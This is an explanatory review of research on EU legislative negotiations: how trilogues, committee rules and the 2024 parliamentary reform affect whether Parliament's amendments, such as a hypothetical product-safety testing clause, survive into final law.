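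Laloux and Delreux argue that their results should temper criticism of trilogues as secretive and undemocratic, because a majority in Parliament or the Council had already backed most of the text. That argument is fair for most of a law, but it is less reassuring for a disputed safety clause, whose final wording may be among the few hundred words that no committee debated in public.

The shares also varied widely by subject. The Commission's share ranged from 53 per cent in laws handled by Parliament's employment committee to 81 per cent in those handled by its regional development committee. Trilogues added 9 per cent of the words in employment laws and only 0.2 per cent in regional development laws. The mandates' share was highest in the environment committee's laws, at 39 per cent.

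The Commission's share was also lower for directives, which member states have to turn into national law, than for regulations, which apply directly. It was lower for deals made late in a Presidency too, although Laloux and Delreux had expected time pressure to make negotiators keep closer to the Commission's text. An approaching European election made no difference. According to the 2021 article, the Commission's share also falls when the institutions' opening positions are further apart, so the 63 per cent figure is a poor guide to contested laws.

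### Do trilogues change proposals more?

Trilogues could still affect how much of the Commission's proposal survives. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, used edit distances to compare proposals with finished laws, and found that both the negotiating procedure and the features of the proposal mattered. Proposals changed more when the institutions reached an early agreement, meaning an informal deal before the later formal stages. One explanation is that Parliament and the Council can agree on changes more easily when they talk directly instead of through the Commission.

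Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, thinks this result comes from the way Cross and Hermansson sorted the files. Some laws, which researchers call trivial agreements, pass at first reading without negotiation because nobody disagrees about them. They made up 19 per cent of Laloux's files from 1999 to 2016 and 23 per cent of the older dataset for 1999–2009. Because these laws change very little, grouping them with laws that went through the formal procedure lowers that group's average amount of change and makes trilogues appear to cause more changes than they do.

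Suppose ten laws go through trilogues and ten through the formal procedure, and in both groups 40 per cent of the proposal's words change. Ten more laws are trivial agreements in which 10 per cent of the words change. Grouping the trivial laws with the formal ones lowers their joint average to 25 per cent, so trilogues seem to change 15 percentage points more of the text. If we compare only the laws on which the institutions disagreed, the difference is zero.

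Laloux ran the analysis both ways on a dataset by another political scientist, Christian Rauh, who scored how far each law had moved from the proposal on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is roughly the probability that a given word of the proposal changed. The numbers below compare each type of law with laws that passed at the formal second reading, controlling for factors such as complexity and disagreement within the institutions.

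| | Trivial agreements grouped with formal laws | Trivial agreements kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Early agreements, 1999–2009 (684 laws) | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Early agreements, 1999–2016 (1,192 laws) | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Trivial agreements, 1999–2009 | not measured | −0.23 |
| Trivial agreements, 1999–2016 | not measured | −0.28 |

When Laloux put trivial agreements in their own group, the effect of early agreements changed sign and became small. When he used the total number of edits instead, as Cross and Hermansson had, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Separating the trivial agreements also raised the share of variation the model explained from 18 to 30 per cent in the larger sample.

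Laloux's argument is stronger, because a law that nobody disputes can't show how disputed laws fare under the formal procedure. Laloux identified informal deals from official documents, so a law with undocumented talks could end up in the trivial group. But it would take many such mistakes to produce a gap this large.

The result also has two possible explanations, as Laloux acknowledges. The Commission may defend its proposals as well in trilogues as it did before, or it may never have been able to defend them, in which case trilogues could not have weakened its influence. Measuring how much a proposal changed can't show which explanation is correct.

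*Trilogues in EU Legislation* (Pierce, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, compared files that had trilogues with files that had none, whether or not the talks led to an early deal. Pierce used DocuToads to count the edits in 295 laws from the 2009–2014 term. The number of edits ranged from 26 to 76,656, with a median of 4,963. Longer proposals had more edits, about 2 to 3 per cent more per extra page, and so did proposals with a more varied vocabulary, which Pierce used as a sign of complexity. Whether a file had a trilogue made no clear difference to the number of edits in any of Pierce's three models.

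This only partly fits Laloux's conclusion. By 2009–2014 the formal procedure had nearly disappeared, so most of Pierce's files without trilogues were probably trivial agreements. Laloux's figures imply that trilogue files should have changed much more than these agreements. Pierce's controls for length and complexity may remove some of that difference, because trilogues are more common on complex files, but perhaps not all of it.

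Pierce also used Wordfish to place each proposal and each finished law on an ideological scale, and found that laws with trilogues moved less along it. If that is right, trilogues would allow plenty of rewording but discourage changes of political direction, which would matter for Parliament's more ambitious amendments. But the evidence is weak. Wordfish did badly in the conciliation test, and the words that distinguish one EU law from another may reflect the laws' subjects as much as their politics.

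### Which side moves further from its mandate

The amount of change to a proposal doesn't show which co-legislator got its way. Laloux and Delreux (2018), in *How much do agents in trilogues deviate from their principals’ instructions?*, used DocuToads to measure how far each side's negotiator ended up from their mandate on 111 laws adopted at first reading after informal talks between December 2012 and 2016.

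Some movement is unavoidable if the two mandates differ, so they subtracted half the distance between the mandates, which is what each side would have to give up if they met exactly in the middle. They then divided by the length of the mandate:

score = (edits between mandate and final text − half the edits between the two mandates) ÷ words in the mandate

If both mandates are 10,000 words long and 4,000 edits apart, each side's fair share of movement is 2,000 edits. If the final text is then 6,000 edits from Parliament's mandate and 4,100 from the Council's, Parliament's score is (6,000 − 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.40 and the Council's is 0.21. These scores match the actual averages, so on average rapporteurs moved almost twice as far beyond the midpoint as Presidencies did.

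The scores broadly matched earlier case studies. A negative score means a side moved less than its half of the gap. On a directive about animal testing, where researchers had found that the rapporteur made most of the concessions, Parliament scored 0.50 and the Council −0.03. On two railway laws that ended close to the Council's wishes, Parliament scored 0.62 and 0.55, and the Council −0.08 and −0.31. On a reserve for the EU's carbon market, where both sides had made large concessions, the scores were 0.63 and 0.58.

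Laloux and Delreux give two reasons for the gap. The Council can write its mandate after seeing Parliament's and tell the Presidency exactly what it may concede. A minority of governments can also block a deal in the Council, whereas rejecting one in Parliament takes a majority, so conceding too much is riskier for the Presidency than for Parliament's negotiators. The size of the rapporteur's political group and of the Presidency's country made no difference.

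These scores are some of the best evidence for a Council advantage because they come directly from the trilogue period and use both mandates. But they have the usual weakness of edit counts, and negotiating strategy can also distort them. If Parliament fills its mandate with demands it plans to trade away, it will score as moving a long way while losing little it cared about. If the Council has already copied Parliament's less troublesome amendments into its own mandate, the Presidency will seem firm partly because the Council made those concessions earlier.

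### Comparing what each side wanted with what it got

Position-based research measures the substance of a dispute instead of its wording. Suppose the Council wants manufacturers to test their own products and Parliament wants an outside laboratory to test all of them. A researcher can put the Council's position at 0 and Parliament's at 100, and ask experts where the final law falls on that scale. If they place it at 30, the Council has done better, even though the law contains a testing requirement that Parliament can call a success. Researchers usually call the closeness of an institution's position to the outcome its bargaining success.

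Thomson's *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011) compared the demands of the institutions and governments with the decisions they reached on more than 300 controversial issues. In their review of the field, Laloux and Delreux cite the book for the conclusion that the Commission and Parliament have less power than the Council but can still shape the result considerably. Political scientists who analysed positions on many proposals from 1999 to 2009 similarly found that Parliament had gained from codecision, the older name for the ordinary legislative procedure, compared with the consultation procedure, in which Parliament gives an opinion that the Council can ignore. But Parliament did not reach parity with the Council, which kept some bargaining advantages.

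Theorists had disagreed about whether to expect this. König and colleagues note that one prediction was that Parliament and the Council would bargain as equals in conciliation, because a law needs the approval of both. Napel and Widgrén (2004) used a mathematical model in *The Inter-Institutional Distribution of Power in EU Codecision* to argue that the Council's voting rule gives it far more influence than Parliament, even if governments and members of Parliament have the same range of opinions.

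A simplified model shows why. The existing law sits at 0, the strictest possible law sits at 100, and members of Parliament are spread evenly between them. A majority in Parliament needs the support of the member in the middle, at 50. If governments are spread evenly too, the Council's 65 per cent population threshold puts its decisive member at 35, because 65 per cent of the population lies at or above that point. In this model, the higher threshold makes the Council more cautious than Parliament.

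A standard solution in bargaining theory picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. At 50, Parliament gains 50 and the Council gains 20, because 50 is 15 points from the Council's preferred position and existing law is 35 points away. The product is 1,000. At 40, the gains are 40 and 30, for a product of 1,200. At 35, each side gains 35, for a product of 1,225, the highest possible. The predicted outcome is therefore the Council's preferred position, which Parliament accepts because it dislikes existing law more than the Council does.

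The model depends on governments being comfortable with no deal, which is plausible when a law would impose new costs on their industries. It is less plausible when the alternative is differing national rules that split the single market, because governments may then want an agreement as much as Parliament does.

Internal disagreement could also affect who wins, but the direction is not obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a divided side can bargain well because it can credibly say it cannot concede more. The political scientist George Tsebelis pointed out that a divided chamber usually has more alternatives to existing law that some majority would accept, which gives the other side more possible deals to pursue.

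The evidence on Parliament mostly goes against Schelling's idea. In the conciliations that König and colleagues studied, unity helped Parliament a great deal. In the 111 trilogue files, rapporteurs whose mandates had narrow support in the committee vote stuck to them no more closely than those with broad support, and disagreement among governments made no difference to how closely Presidencies stuck to their mandates. Pierce found that laws changed less when the lead committee's politics were far from those of the full Parliament. This may mean that a divided Parliament gets fewer amendments through, though Pierce did not measure whose amendments changed the laws.

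Some researchers find that informal talks favour Parliament. Laloux cites Costello and Thomson (2011) and Broniecki (2019) as evidence that trilogues have strengthened it at the Council's expense. Broniecki argues that the Council sees less of what happens inside Parliament when talks are informal, which strengthens Parliament's bargaining position. Häge and Kaeding also concluded from two transport laws that Parliament gains from informal talks, though others, including Kreppel, dispute this. A gain for Parliament would not contradict the finding that the Council is ahead overall, because Parliament could do better in trilogues than under the formal procedure and still do worse than the Council.

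### How Parliament can win most amendments and lose the argument

A hypothetical product safety law shows how the measures can give such different results for the same negotiation. Parliament's mandate contains 40 amendments. The Council accepts the 30 uncontroversial ones and disputes the other ten, which concern testing by outside laboratories, the range of products covered and the date the law starts to apply. Of these ten, it eventually accepts the two on the date in full and four others in part, and rejects the remaining four.

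On a scale where 0 is the Council's position and 100 is Parliament's, the final law scores 10 on testing, because it requires an outside laboratory only "where appropriate". It scores 25 on the range of products and 100 on the date.

| Measure | Parliament's result |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, with half credit for partial acceptance | 85% |
| Disputed demands that survive in some form | 3 of 3 |
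| Average distance from the Council's position to Parliament's | 45% |
| Disputed points on which the law is closer to Parliament | 1 of 3 |

All four results are correct. The 30 uncontroversial amendments raise the acceptance rate. Kirpsza's method of counting surviving demands excludes those amendments, but counts the weakened testing requirement as a full success for Parliament. This may partly explain how 70 per cent of the disputed demands in Kirpsza's study could succeed even though position-based research finds that the Council has more influence. The last two rows show how far Parliament moved the Council, and their results would be worse for Parliament if it cared more about testing than about the date.

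The measures also treat refusals differently. An acceptance rate covers only the changes that Parliament asked for, and the Council often gets what it wants by keeping something out. *Explaining the European Parliament's Legislative Clout* (Mahr and Ringe, 2016), the source of the large count, also found that the rate fell as ideological distance from the Council grew, as one would expect if the rate depends heavily on how often Parliament asks for things the Council was already willing to give.

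For a safety provision that governments oppose, the position-based findings are therefore a better guide than the average acceptance rate. They suggest that the provision is more likely to be weakened than removed, and that its final strength will probably be closer to what the Council wanted. If governments don't object, the provision belongs with the 30 easy amendments, and its chances of survival are much better than any of the averages for disputed points.

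## What committees other than the lead committee can achieve

An amendment has to get into Parliament's negotiating mandate before it can be negotiated in a trilogue, and the lead committee controls most of that process. Sometimes another committee cares more about the amendment. Suppose the internal market committee leads on a product safety law, and the environment and public health committee wants an outside laboratory to test every product that contains certain chemicals. Most members of the internal market committee think this would cost too much. Whether the clause gets into the mandate depends partly on the environment committee's formal status on the file, and Parliament rewrote the rules on that status in 2024.

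### Opinions, associated committees and joint committees

A committee usually takes part in another committee's file by giving an opinion, which on a proposed law consists of amendments. Until July 2024, the lead committee had to vote on these amendments but could reject them all, and the opinion-giving committee could not then take them to the plenary. The environment committee would have needed a political group, or a few dozen members, to table its clause there. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform "Parliament 2024"* (2024) shows the old and new rules side by side.

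Under the former Rule 57, a committee could get stronger rights by becoming an associated committee. The Conference of Presidents, which consists of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, could grant this status if a proposal fell almost equally within the fields of two or more committees, or if different parts of it belonged to different committees. The committees then had to agree on a timetable, and their chairs and rapporteurs had to decide which parts of the text fell to one committee alone (its "exclusive competence") and which parts they shared. If they couldn't agree, any of the committees could take the dispute to the Conference of Presidents.

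On matters of exclusive competence, the lead committee had to accept the associated committee's amendments without a vote. For example, if the environment committee had exclusive competence over the rules on chemicals, its amendment on testing would have gone into the report even if every member of the internal market committee, as lead, opposed it. If the lead committee broke this rule, the associated committee could table its amendments directly in plenary. On shared matters, the lead committee voted as usual, but the associated committee could resubmit rejected amendments in plenary.

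Exclusive competence had limited power because it covered only parts of a law. The environment committee might have controlled the article on testing while the internal market committee wrote the definition of the products to be tested. A narrow definition could have left very few products subject to testing.

Rule 57 also gave an associated committee few rights in talks with the Council. It guaranteed the committee's rapporteur a place in Parliament's delegation only in conciliation, which has since fallen out of use. For trilogues, Parliament's negotiating team had to include "at least" the shadow rapporteurs who wanted to take part, so Parliament could include an associated committee's rapporteur but didn't have to.

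Parliament used the procedure for 139 of 1,675 reports in 2004–2009 (8 per cent) and 82 of 1,172 from 2009 to July 2012 (7 per cent), according to figures from its data services in Burns (2013), *Consensus and compromise become ordinary*. The data services warned that they may have counted some files twice.

Parliament could also put several committees in the lead together, under the joint committee procedure in Rule 58. Before the reform, the subject had to be of major importance and fall inseparably within all their remits. The committees' rapporteurs write a single draft report, which the committees debate and vote on jointly. The internal market and civil liberties committees led on the AI Act this way, with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache as rapporteurs (European Parliament, *Draft Voting List*, 2023).

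A joint committee takes full part in the lead committee's work, including the negotiations, but it decides no part of the text alone. Suppose the environment committee has 80 members and backs its testing clause by 50 votes to 30, while the internal market committee has 50 members and opposes the clause by 40 to 10. The joint vote is 60 in favour and 70 against, so the clause fails. Under Rule 57, the environment committee could have insisted on the clause if it had exclusive competence.

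### What changed in July 2024

On 10 April 2024 Parliament voted to delete Rule 57, and the change took effect on 16 July. The old rule continued to apply to a file with an associated committee until the law was adopted, if the lead committee had adopted its report before the term's last plenary session. The Conference of Presidents had to work out transitional arrangements for the other files.

Parliament replaced associated status with new rights for every opinion-giving committee. Except for a few special types of opinion, such a committee can now table amendments directly in plenary after the lead committee has rejected them. Amendments outside the committee's own field are inadmissible. The committee can also demand a plenary vote on the lead committee's decision to open negotiations. At first reading, its rapporteur can attend, as an adviser, the lead rapporteur's meetings with the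 shadow rapporteurs and the meetings that prepare for trilogues. The rule on opinions is Rule 57 in the July 2025 rulebook (European Parliament, 2025), so "Rule 57" means different things before and after the reform. The right to demand a vote on the mandate is in a separate rule on negotiations.

| Environment committee's status | In the lead committee | If the lead committee refuses the clause |
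|---|---|---|
| Opinion-giving, until July 2024 | Lead committee votes on the clause | Only a political group or enough members can table it in plenary |
| Associated, shared competence | Lead committee votes on the clause | Environment committee can table it in plenary |
| Associated, exclusive competence | Clause goes into the report without a vote | Environment committee can table it in plenary |
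| Opinion-giving, since July 2024 | Lead committee votes on the clause | Environment committee can table it in plenary and demand a vote on the mandate |
| Joint committee | Both committees vote as one | Only a political group or enough members can table it in plenary |

Every opinion-giving committee now has roughly the rights that an associated committee used to have on shared matters, and can also challenge the mandate. But no specialist committee can force a clause into the report any more.

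The right to table amendments in plenary helps a committee only if the plenary votes on amendments before the trilogue, and most first-reading mandates come straight from a committee without such a vote. On such a file, the environment committee would first have to challenge the mandate and win, which no opponent managed in 2019–2024. A committee that objects to one clause might do better than opponents of a whole law, but it would have to persuade most of the chamber to reopen a compromise among the large groups. An amendment tabled after the trilogue would have even less chance, because it would reopen the deal with the Council.

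Other committees could still benefit from threatening a plenary vote. The internal market committee might accept a weaker testing clause, perhaps one covering only the most dangerous chemicals, to avoid a public fight with another committee. The procedural rules don't show how often this happens, and the reform is too recent for good data.

The adviser's role has a similar limit. If the Council offers to accept testing "where appropriate", the environment committee's rapporteur can explain at the preparatory meeting that this would leave the duty with almost no effect, but can't veto the offer and has no seat in the trilogue. The new rules on Parliament's negotiating team no longer contain the words "at least", so the team now consists of the lead committee's negotiators and the shadow rapporteurs.

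The budget committee is the exception. If a proposal affects the EU budget, the committee can write an assessment with its own budgetary amendments, which become part of the report. The lead committee cannot amend the same points, and the budget committee's rapporteur joins the negotiating team. This is close to the old exclusive competence, but with a guaranteed place in the trilogue. Parliament created nothing similar for health, fundamental rights or safety.

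The reform also made it easier for committees to share the lead. Two or three committees can now do so if none of them has the strongest claim, and the subject no longer has to be of major importance. The President assigns each proposal at the start, and a committee has two weeks to challenge the decision. A committee that cares a lot about a law may gain more influence by challenging the decision than by writing an opinion later.

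### How much other committees gain

Burns examined the climate change package that the EU adopted at the end of 2008, drawing partly on interviews with officials and a member of Parliament. Several committees worked on these laws, which Parliament and the Council settled in early agreements. The committees mostly cooperated successfully, though in one case they clashed and the lead committee lost influence. This suggests that adding committees to a file doesn't usually derail it. The study doesn't show how many of the other committees' amendments became law, and the package's prominence and tight timetable may have given everyone unusual reasons to cooperate.

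*The predictors of party group bargaining success in the European Parliament* (Bicchi, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Bicchi used interviews to find out what each political group wanted on 31 legislative proposals from 2019–2024, and compared this with the position Parliament adopted. Groups did better when one of their members was the lead committee's rapporteur. Having the rapporteur in another committee made little difference.

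This is bad news for a group that hopes to shape a law through an opinion, but it doesn't show that opinions have no effect. Bicchi measured how close Parliament's position came to each group's wishes. If all the groups on the environment committee want the testing clause and it gets into the mandate, the opinion has succeeded without giving its rapporteur's group an advantage over the others. With only 31 proposals, the study could also easily miss a small effect. All of the proposals date from before the reform, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the new rights.

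Groups whose views were closer to the Council's did worse inside Parliament, which Bicchi takes as a sign that Parliament positions itself strategically for the trilogue. If members deliberately adopt a mandate some way from the Council's position, an ambitious clause from another committee might get into it partly as something to trade away later.

*War of Words* (Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2020) has the largest dataset, which allows a comparison between opinion committees' amendments and others. Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran collected 237,177 amendments that members proposed in committee between 2009 and 2019, and split them into 449,493 edits, each a run of words that a member wants to add, delete or replace. Parliament doesn't publish the vote on each edit, so they checked whether it appeared in the committee's final report or opinion. Committees accepted 37.7 per cent of edits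 in the 2009–2014 term and 25.7 per cent in 2014–2019.

Kristof, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *War of Words II*, then built a model to predict which edits succeed. Each edit gets a score *s*, which depends on its authors, wording and origin, and each file gets a score *d* for how hard it is to amend. If nobody else has proposed a change to the same words, the chance that the committee accepts the edit is

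chance = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + eᵈ)

Each rival edit to the same words adds a term to the denominator, which lowers the chance of success. The odds of success against the original text are eˢ⁻ᵈ, so adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table applies the 2014–2019 estimates to an edit that would otherwise have had the average 26 per cent chance of success.

| Feature of the edit | Change in *s* − *d* | Odds multiplied by | A 26% chance becomes |
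|---|---|---|---|
| The file's rapporteur is an author | 1.19 | 3.3 | 53% |
| It changes an opinion, not a report | 0.59 | 1.8 | 38% |
| It comes from an opinion committee | 0.16 | 1.2 | 29% |
| It has a written justification | 0.08 | 1.1 | 27% |

An amendment from an opinion committee already has that committee's majority behind it, but this barely raises its chance of adoption in the lead committee. The true effect for ordinary opinions may be even smaller, because the model groups all edits from outside committees together and so probably includes some that the lead committee had to accept without a vote under Rule 57.

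The second row shows why opinions can look more useful than they are. A member who wants a testing clause will find it easier to get one into the environment committee's opinion than into the lead committee's report. But the lead committee must then vote on the clause, and being in the opinion gives it little advantage over any other member's amendment.

### Rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and the wording of amendments

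Evidence from inside committees suggests that influence lies with a small group of members who hold posts on the file. In *Changing the output*, Hurka (2013) studied 550 amendments by 55 members of the environment committee. Competing amendments rarely defeated the rapporteur's, although rapporteurs were often willing to compromise. A member's left–right position made no decisive difference. Members with ties to green interest groups seemed to play a larger part in writing environmental policy than those without.

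Hurka's finding about green groups fits a committee that mainly deals with the environment. It's less clear that members with ties to safety campaigners would have the same advantage in a committee that mostly deals with markets or industry. And if the environment committee is only giving an opinion, its amendments still have to pass a vote in the lead committee, whose members may not share its members' sympathies.

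Steinecke (2022), in *Shadows as leaders?*, analysed 1,524 committee amendments using a model that accounts for clustering among them, and found that shadow rapporteurs shaped the committee's report. Steinecke argues that this keeps the rapporteur in check, because the report binds whoever later negotiates for Parliament.

Given these results, the lead committee's shadow rapporteurs probably matter more to other committees than the opinions those committees send. Shadow rapporteurs help write the compromise amendments and can attend the trilogue. If the environment committee's members persuade their own groups' shadow rapporteurs to back the testing clause, it has supporters at both stages. With only an opinion, the clause depends on people who may never have wanted it.

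Researchers disagree about how far rapporteurs can pull Parliament towards their own views. Costello and Thomson (2010), in *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, found that Parliament's position depended most on the views of its median member, who has equal numbers of members on either side. Rapporteurs did influence files with early agreements, but mainly to serve national interests. Bicchi found that rapporteurs systematically help their political groups, and that mandates tend to follow the middle of the "grand coalition" of large mainstream groups instead of the middle of the whole chamber. Costello and Thomson's data come from earlier terms, so Parliament may have changed since. Both results imply that a clause needs support near the political centre, whichever committee it comes from.

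The share of amendments that get through also depends heavily on the file. Kristof and colleagues counted 96 edits to a technical file on transportable pressure equipment. None of them conflicted with each other, and the committee accepted 97 per cent. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, attracted 3,154 edits, and the committee accepted 9 per cent. For the 2019 copyright directive, the committee accepted 2.6 per cent of 2,657 edits.

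These rates are low partly because Kristof and colleagues counted an edit as accepted only if it closely matched an edit in the final report. If the rapporteur merges five testing clauses into one compromise amendment, the method could record five failures even though the compromise includes part of each. The error is probably largest on the laws people care about most, because contested files have more compromises.

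In the model's 2014–2019 results, edits that inserted "should" were more likely to succeed, and edits that inserted "must" were more likely to fail. That is discouraging for anyone who wants binding safety duties, but Kristof and colleagues looked only at the most predictive of more than 10,000 terms and found some of the patterns hard to interpret. "Must" may also be common in amendments to laws that were already controversial.

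All of this research measures success inside Parliament. Hurka, Steinecke, and Kristof and colleagues stop at the report or opinion that a committee adopts, and Bicchi stops at Parliament's position. None of them follows amendments through the trilogue, so a clause they count as a success may be missing from the final law. Daniel and Thierse's *Individual amending activity in the European Parliament committee system* is about why members propose committee amendments in the first place.

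### When a deal replaces the committee's text

*Legislative Power of the European Parliament Committees* (Yordanova, 2009), a conference draft, covers 265 reports by the nine busiest committees between 2004 and March 2009. Yordanova calculated what share of the amendments adopted by the plenary at first reading came from the lead committee's report. She left out reports with no committee amendments.

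When there was no early agreement, 91 per cent of the plenary's amendments came from the committee. When Parliament's negotiators made a deal with the Council after the committee had voted, the share was 30 per cent. In many of these cases, the political groups tabled the agreed text in plenary as a new set of amendments, and the committee's amendments lapsed.

| Lead committee | Reports | Share from committee, no early agreement | Share from committee, deal after its vote | Number of such deals |
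|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 24 | 97% | 89% | 9 |
| Employment | 22 | 98% | 69% | 10 |
| Civil liberties | 31 | 94% | 67% | 5 |
| Legal affairs | 20 | 94% | 36% | 10 |
| Culture | 20 | 92% | 29% | 5 |
| Internal market | 21 | 94% | 27% | 15 |
| Transport | 41 | 94% | 18% | 13 |
| Economic affairs | 23 | 89% | 16% | 14 |
| Environment | 63 | 80% | 5% | 28 |
| All nine | 265 | 91% | 30% | 109 |

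Some of these averages rest on only a few deals and could be due to chance. To test this, Yordanova drew 10,000 random groups of the same number of reports for each average and checked how often they produced a result as extreme. The environment committee's 5 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the internal market committee's 27 per cent could be.

The gap remained when Yordanova controlled for the subject, the rapporteur's background and the size of the committee's majority. With these controls, a deal after the committee vote raised the share of amendments from outside the committee by 61 percentage points. Each additional committee that gave an opinion raised it by another 1.6 points, but this estimate was only weakly significant. It also doesn't show that those committees got their own amendments adopted, because ordinary opinion-giving committees couldn't table amendments in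 plenary at the time. Yordanova used their number as a measure of how complicated a file was.

The plenary also rejected about 30 per cent fewer committee amendments when the rapporteur was an expert in the field. By contrast, Mahr and Ringe found that expert rapporteurs did worse with the Council in 1999–2004, so expertise may do more to persuade fellow members than to persuade governments.

Whitaker's *Legislative Organization in the European Parliament (EP)* cites Yordanova's later book on the same parliamentary term, *Organising the European Parliament* (2013), for the conclusion that early agreements have undermined the committees. The figures need careful reading today, because rapporteurs in 2004–2009 often negotiated before their committee had given them a mandate. When negotiators reached a deal before the committee vote, the plenary usually adopted the committee's whole report,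 but only because the report already contained the deal.

The 30 per cent figure probably also understates how much of a committee's work survived, because Yordanova counts a clause that negotiators reworded slightly the same way as one they dropped. If they kept a testing clause but changed a few words, for example, the new version would count as coming from the deal, not from the committee's report.

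## What happens to amendments during a trilogue

Acceptance rates and edit counts compare texts from before a trilogue with texts from after it. A researcher who wants to know what negotiators do to an amendment in between has to interview them or observe the negotiations. Egendal (2025) did both for *The Corridors of Power in Brussels*, a doctoral dissertation at Aarhus University. He held 62 interviews with 63 people who work on trilogues: 28 from Parliament, 19 from the Council side and 16 from the Commission. Four were members of Parliament and two were ambassadors who had negotiated for a Council Presidency. Most of the others were staff, and no commissioner agreed to take part. Between September 2023 and February 2024, he also observed several of Parliament's preparatory meetings and, as its guest, three trilogues, two of which ended in a deal.

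Egendal is Danish, as are almost a third of his interviewees, and he watched the negotiations from Parliament's side. He studied trilogues in general rather than particular laws, and promised his interviewees anonymity. The dissertation is therefore good evidence of how negotiators treat amendments, but it can't show how often each kind of treatment occurs.

### Before the first meeting

Parliament's staff start by trying to find out how firm the Council's position is. If the Council's mandate for a product safety law has no testing clause, 20 governments may oppose one, or three may oppose it while the rest don't care. The Council publishes no record of each government's position, so staff have to ask around the member states' missions in Brussels. One adviser told Egendal that Parliament's side put serious effort into this only for its top-priority files.

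The two sides also agree informally on how to run the talks. A diplomat who worked for one Presidency invited his counterparts from the other institutions to his home for a four-hour lunch, at which they discussed how to group the articles and where to start.

The first trilogue usually lasts little more than an hour. The negotiators present their mandates, name their priorities, set dates and hand most of the text to their staff. They rarely settle an amendment at this meeting, but failing to mention one can weaken it. A Parliament adviser said it is much harder to present a point as a political priority later if Parliament didn't raise it early. If the rapporteur talks about deadlines and fines but never mentions the testing clause, the Council's negotiators have reason to think Parliament will give it up easily.

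### Sorting the lines

The four-column document is too long for politicians to go through together. A short one may have just under 100 pages, and the one for the AI Act had almost 900. Staff therefore sort its lines into technical ones, which they settle themselves, and political ones, which they leave to the rapporteur and the Presidency. Officials of the lead committee usually propose the split for Parliament, the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs approve it, and staff from both sides then agree on a common version. Colours show the status of each line.

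| Colour | Meaning | What happens to a Parliament amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Provisional agreement | The agreed version stands, which may be Parliament's, the Council's or a mixture |
| Yellow | Staff need more facts, time or guidance | Staff keep redrafting it |
| Red | The mandates are far apart on an important point, or staff have failed to agree | It waits for the politicians, often until the last trilogue |

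Staff consider how far apart the mandates are and whether the difference matters. One assistant said that negotiators could argue at length over whether a deadline should be three or four days, but that politicians shouldn't have to decide it. Politicians more often deal with large numbers, dates, definitions and the scope of the law. The testing clause would therefore go to the political level. Amendments on how quickly a laboratory must report, or which records a manufacturer must keep, would probably stay with the staff.

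Staff settle most of the text. One Parliament adviser guessed that their share was about 90 per cent, and the Swedish Presidency of 2023 counted four technical meetings for every political one. Another adviser said that in 2009 politicians discussed everything and left only some of the wording to staff, but by 2020 staff discussed everything and referred to politicians only what they couldn't solve.

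An amendment can disappear at this stage without any politician in the trilogue discussing it. On one file, after an unsuccessful second trilogue, staff increased technical meetings from one and a half days a week to almost every day. Parliament's side in particular then dropped some of its many amendments to speed things up. Any political group can ask for a political discussion of a line, though one adviser admitted that negotiators sometimes ignore a small group. Another said that sometimes nobody checks the list, and that anyone who later asks why a point was treated as technical is told that Parliament has already agreed to it.

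What staff win at the technical level can also weaken Parliament's case on the political points. An assistant described telling politicians that they couldn't push much further on a political point because Parliament had already won so much elsewhere. Thirty accepted amendments on labels and record-keeping could therefore raise Parliament's acceptance rate while making it harder to win the testing clause, the amendment it cared about most.

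### Between meetings

Before a trilogue, negotiators try to work out roughly how it will end, which they call "pre-cooking". Much of this happens in drafting sessions, where a few staff from two or three of the institutions write compromise text. A Commission official said that on one file these sessions had settled most issues, so the larger technical meetings were mostly for show. The official didn't know whether Parliament's other political groups were aware of the drafting sessions.

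The Presidency, meanwhile, looks for more flexibility in its own mandate. It talks privately with individual governments, in what insiders call confessionals. A government's representative may read out a long, principled objection at a Council meeting for domestic political reasons, then tell the Presidency in one of these talks what the government really can't accept. A government that officially rejects the testing clause might therefore accept a weaker one.

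Staff then have to write that weaker version. They can narrow or delay the duty, move it to a recital, leave it to a delegated act, or replace it with a review clause, which requires the Commission to report by a certain date on whether the law should require outside testing. The Council gives up very little by accepting a review clause, because manufacturers get no new duty and any future one would usually need a new proposal and a new negotiation. Parliament's negotiators can still tell their colleagues that the law deals with the issue.

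Measures of survival may give some credit for such results. Ripoll Servent and Panning (2021), in *Engaging the disengaged?*, followed amendments to a landfill directive and an asylum regulation into the trilogues. They scored each amendment from 0 to 1, with 0.25 if only a small detail got into the agreement and 0.75 if almost all of it did. The testing amendment might score 0.25 for a review clause, although no manufacturer would have to test anything.

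### Who is in the room, and why they leave it

Between 30 and 60 people usually attend a trilogue, and 100 can attend when the file is controversial. Parliament's negotiators bring their assistants and advisers. An ambassador or deputy ambassador from the country that holds the Presidency usually speaks for the Council, with help from the Council's permanent staff. The other 26 governments do not attend. A commissioner or a senior official leads the Commission's team.

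Negotiators don't like to make offers in front of so many people. One assistant explained that if you say you could give way under certain conditions, people may forget the conditions, but everybody remembers that you can give way. Offers made in the main room also tend to leak.

The chair therefore calls breaks. In some of them, each delegation talks alone, and the Presidency phones or texts the governments with the strongest objections. In others, the chief negotiators meet in a small room with a few aides, and the shadow rapporteurs often have to wait outside. On one file, the shadow rapporteurs feared that the rapporteur would come back with a finished deal and kept texting to ask what was going on. The rapporteur normally has to return to them before accepting anything, but by then they are judging a whole package. A shadow rapporteur who cares mainly about the testing clause may be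 the only one who thinks losing it is a reason to refuse the deal.

The small room also suits the tactic Schelling described, in which negotiators say their hands are tied. A member of a commissioner's staff recalled that, during one break, the Council's side named the governments that would not accept certain points. The rapporteur was ready to drop all of Parliament's other requests to keep one he thought important.

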